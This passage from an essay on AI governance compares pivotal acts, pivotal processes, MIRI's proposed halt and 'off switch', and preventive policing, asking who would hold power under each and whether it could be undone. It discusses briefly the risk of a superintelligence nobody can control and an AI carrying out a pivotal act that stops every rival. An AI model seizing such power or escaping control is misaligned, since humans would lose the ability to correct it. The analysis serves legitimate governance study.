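But if the AI is safe and each group has a 90% chance of recognising this, all five will agree only 59% of the time. So shared control, though much better at preventing a reckless act, is also much more likely to block a necessary one. Bensinger thought AGI would destroy the world within a few years of its invention without some such change, so he feared delay more than Critch did. He gave a pivotal process only a 2% to 5% chance of being what saved the future. Another participant in the discussion gave pivotal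 acts about the same odds.

Nate Soares of MIRI answered the moral objection that a small group should not control humanity's future. He would have preferred a competent worldwide effort but did not expect one, so he thought the responsibility would fall to whoever had the technology. He argued that this group should end the immediate danger without imposing its own values, then leave the larger decisions to a process in which values could keep developing. He compared a group imposing its values to the ancient Romans fixing their morals for all time.

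Soares was fairly optimistic that such a group would give up its power, because he expected people capable of solving alignment to be unusually sensible. However, the people who build a powerful AI may not be the ones who decide how to use it. Many Manhattan Project scientists wanted international control of atomic energy after the war, but as Bostrom notes, governments had by then taken nuclear policy out of their hands.

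Yudkowsky and Soares have since called for an international ban in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). That brings them closer to Critch's view that many governments should act together, although a ban would still need to be backed by force.

### Who would hold the power

All of these plans concentrate power, but they give it to different people.

| Plan | What it concentrates | Who would hold it | Could people undo it? |
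|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide preventive policing | Information about everyone and the power to intervene | Governments or a world authority | With difficulty, since the system could suppress its opponents |
| MIRI's halt | Control of AI chips and research | The United States and China at first | Yes, by agreement or by leaving |
| Pivotal act | The power to stop every rival | One company or government, or its AI | Probably only if the holder agreed |
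| Pivotal process | Several separate powers to shut down AI | Many governments and companies | In parts, if no member dominated the rest |

MIRI's halt is the easiest to reverse. If it proved to be a mistake, governments could lift it, although people would not get back the lost years of medical or economic progress. This also makes it easy to abandon the halt too soon. Making a pivotal act hard for dangerous rivals to reverse would also make it hard for anyone to correct.

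Scher and colleagues admit that governments could misuse the power to track researchers and control AI chips. They argue that the present course is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. This danger is serious, but it is different from the danger of a superintelligence that nobody can control. A halt that lasted too long could also leave governments with extensive powers over computing after the reason for them had gone.

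MIRI's *Summary: AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* recommends first building an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and equipment that would let the world stop AI development if it decided to. Like Bostrom's unused surveillance system, this would save time in an emergency but give its owners power they could abuse. MIRI expects the danger of lasting tyranny to be fairly low if many countries build the switch together, and higher if one country has already won a race for AI. However, the council in MIRI's draft treaty would begin with only two members.

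Ending the halt might also concentrate risk. One condition Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting it is a single AI project that the whole world monitors. Such a project would remove the pressure to race, but a mistake there could still harm everyone, and no rival project would exist to reveal it.
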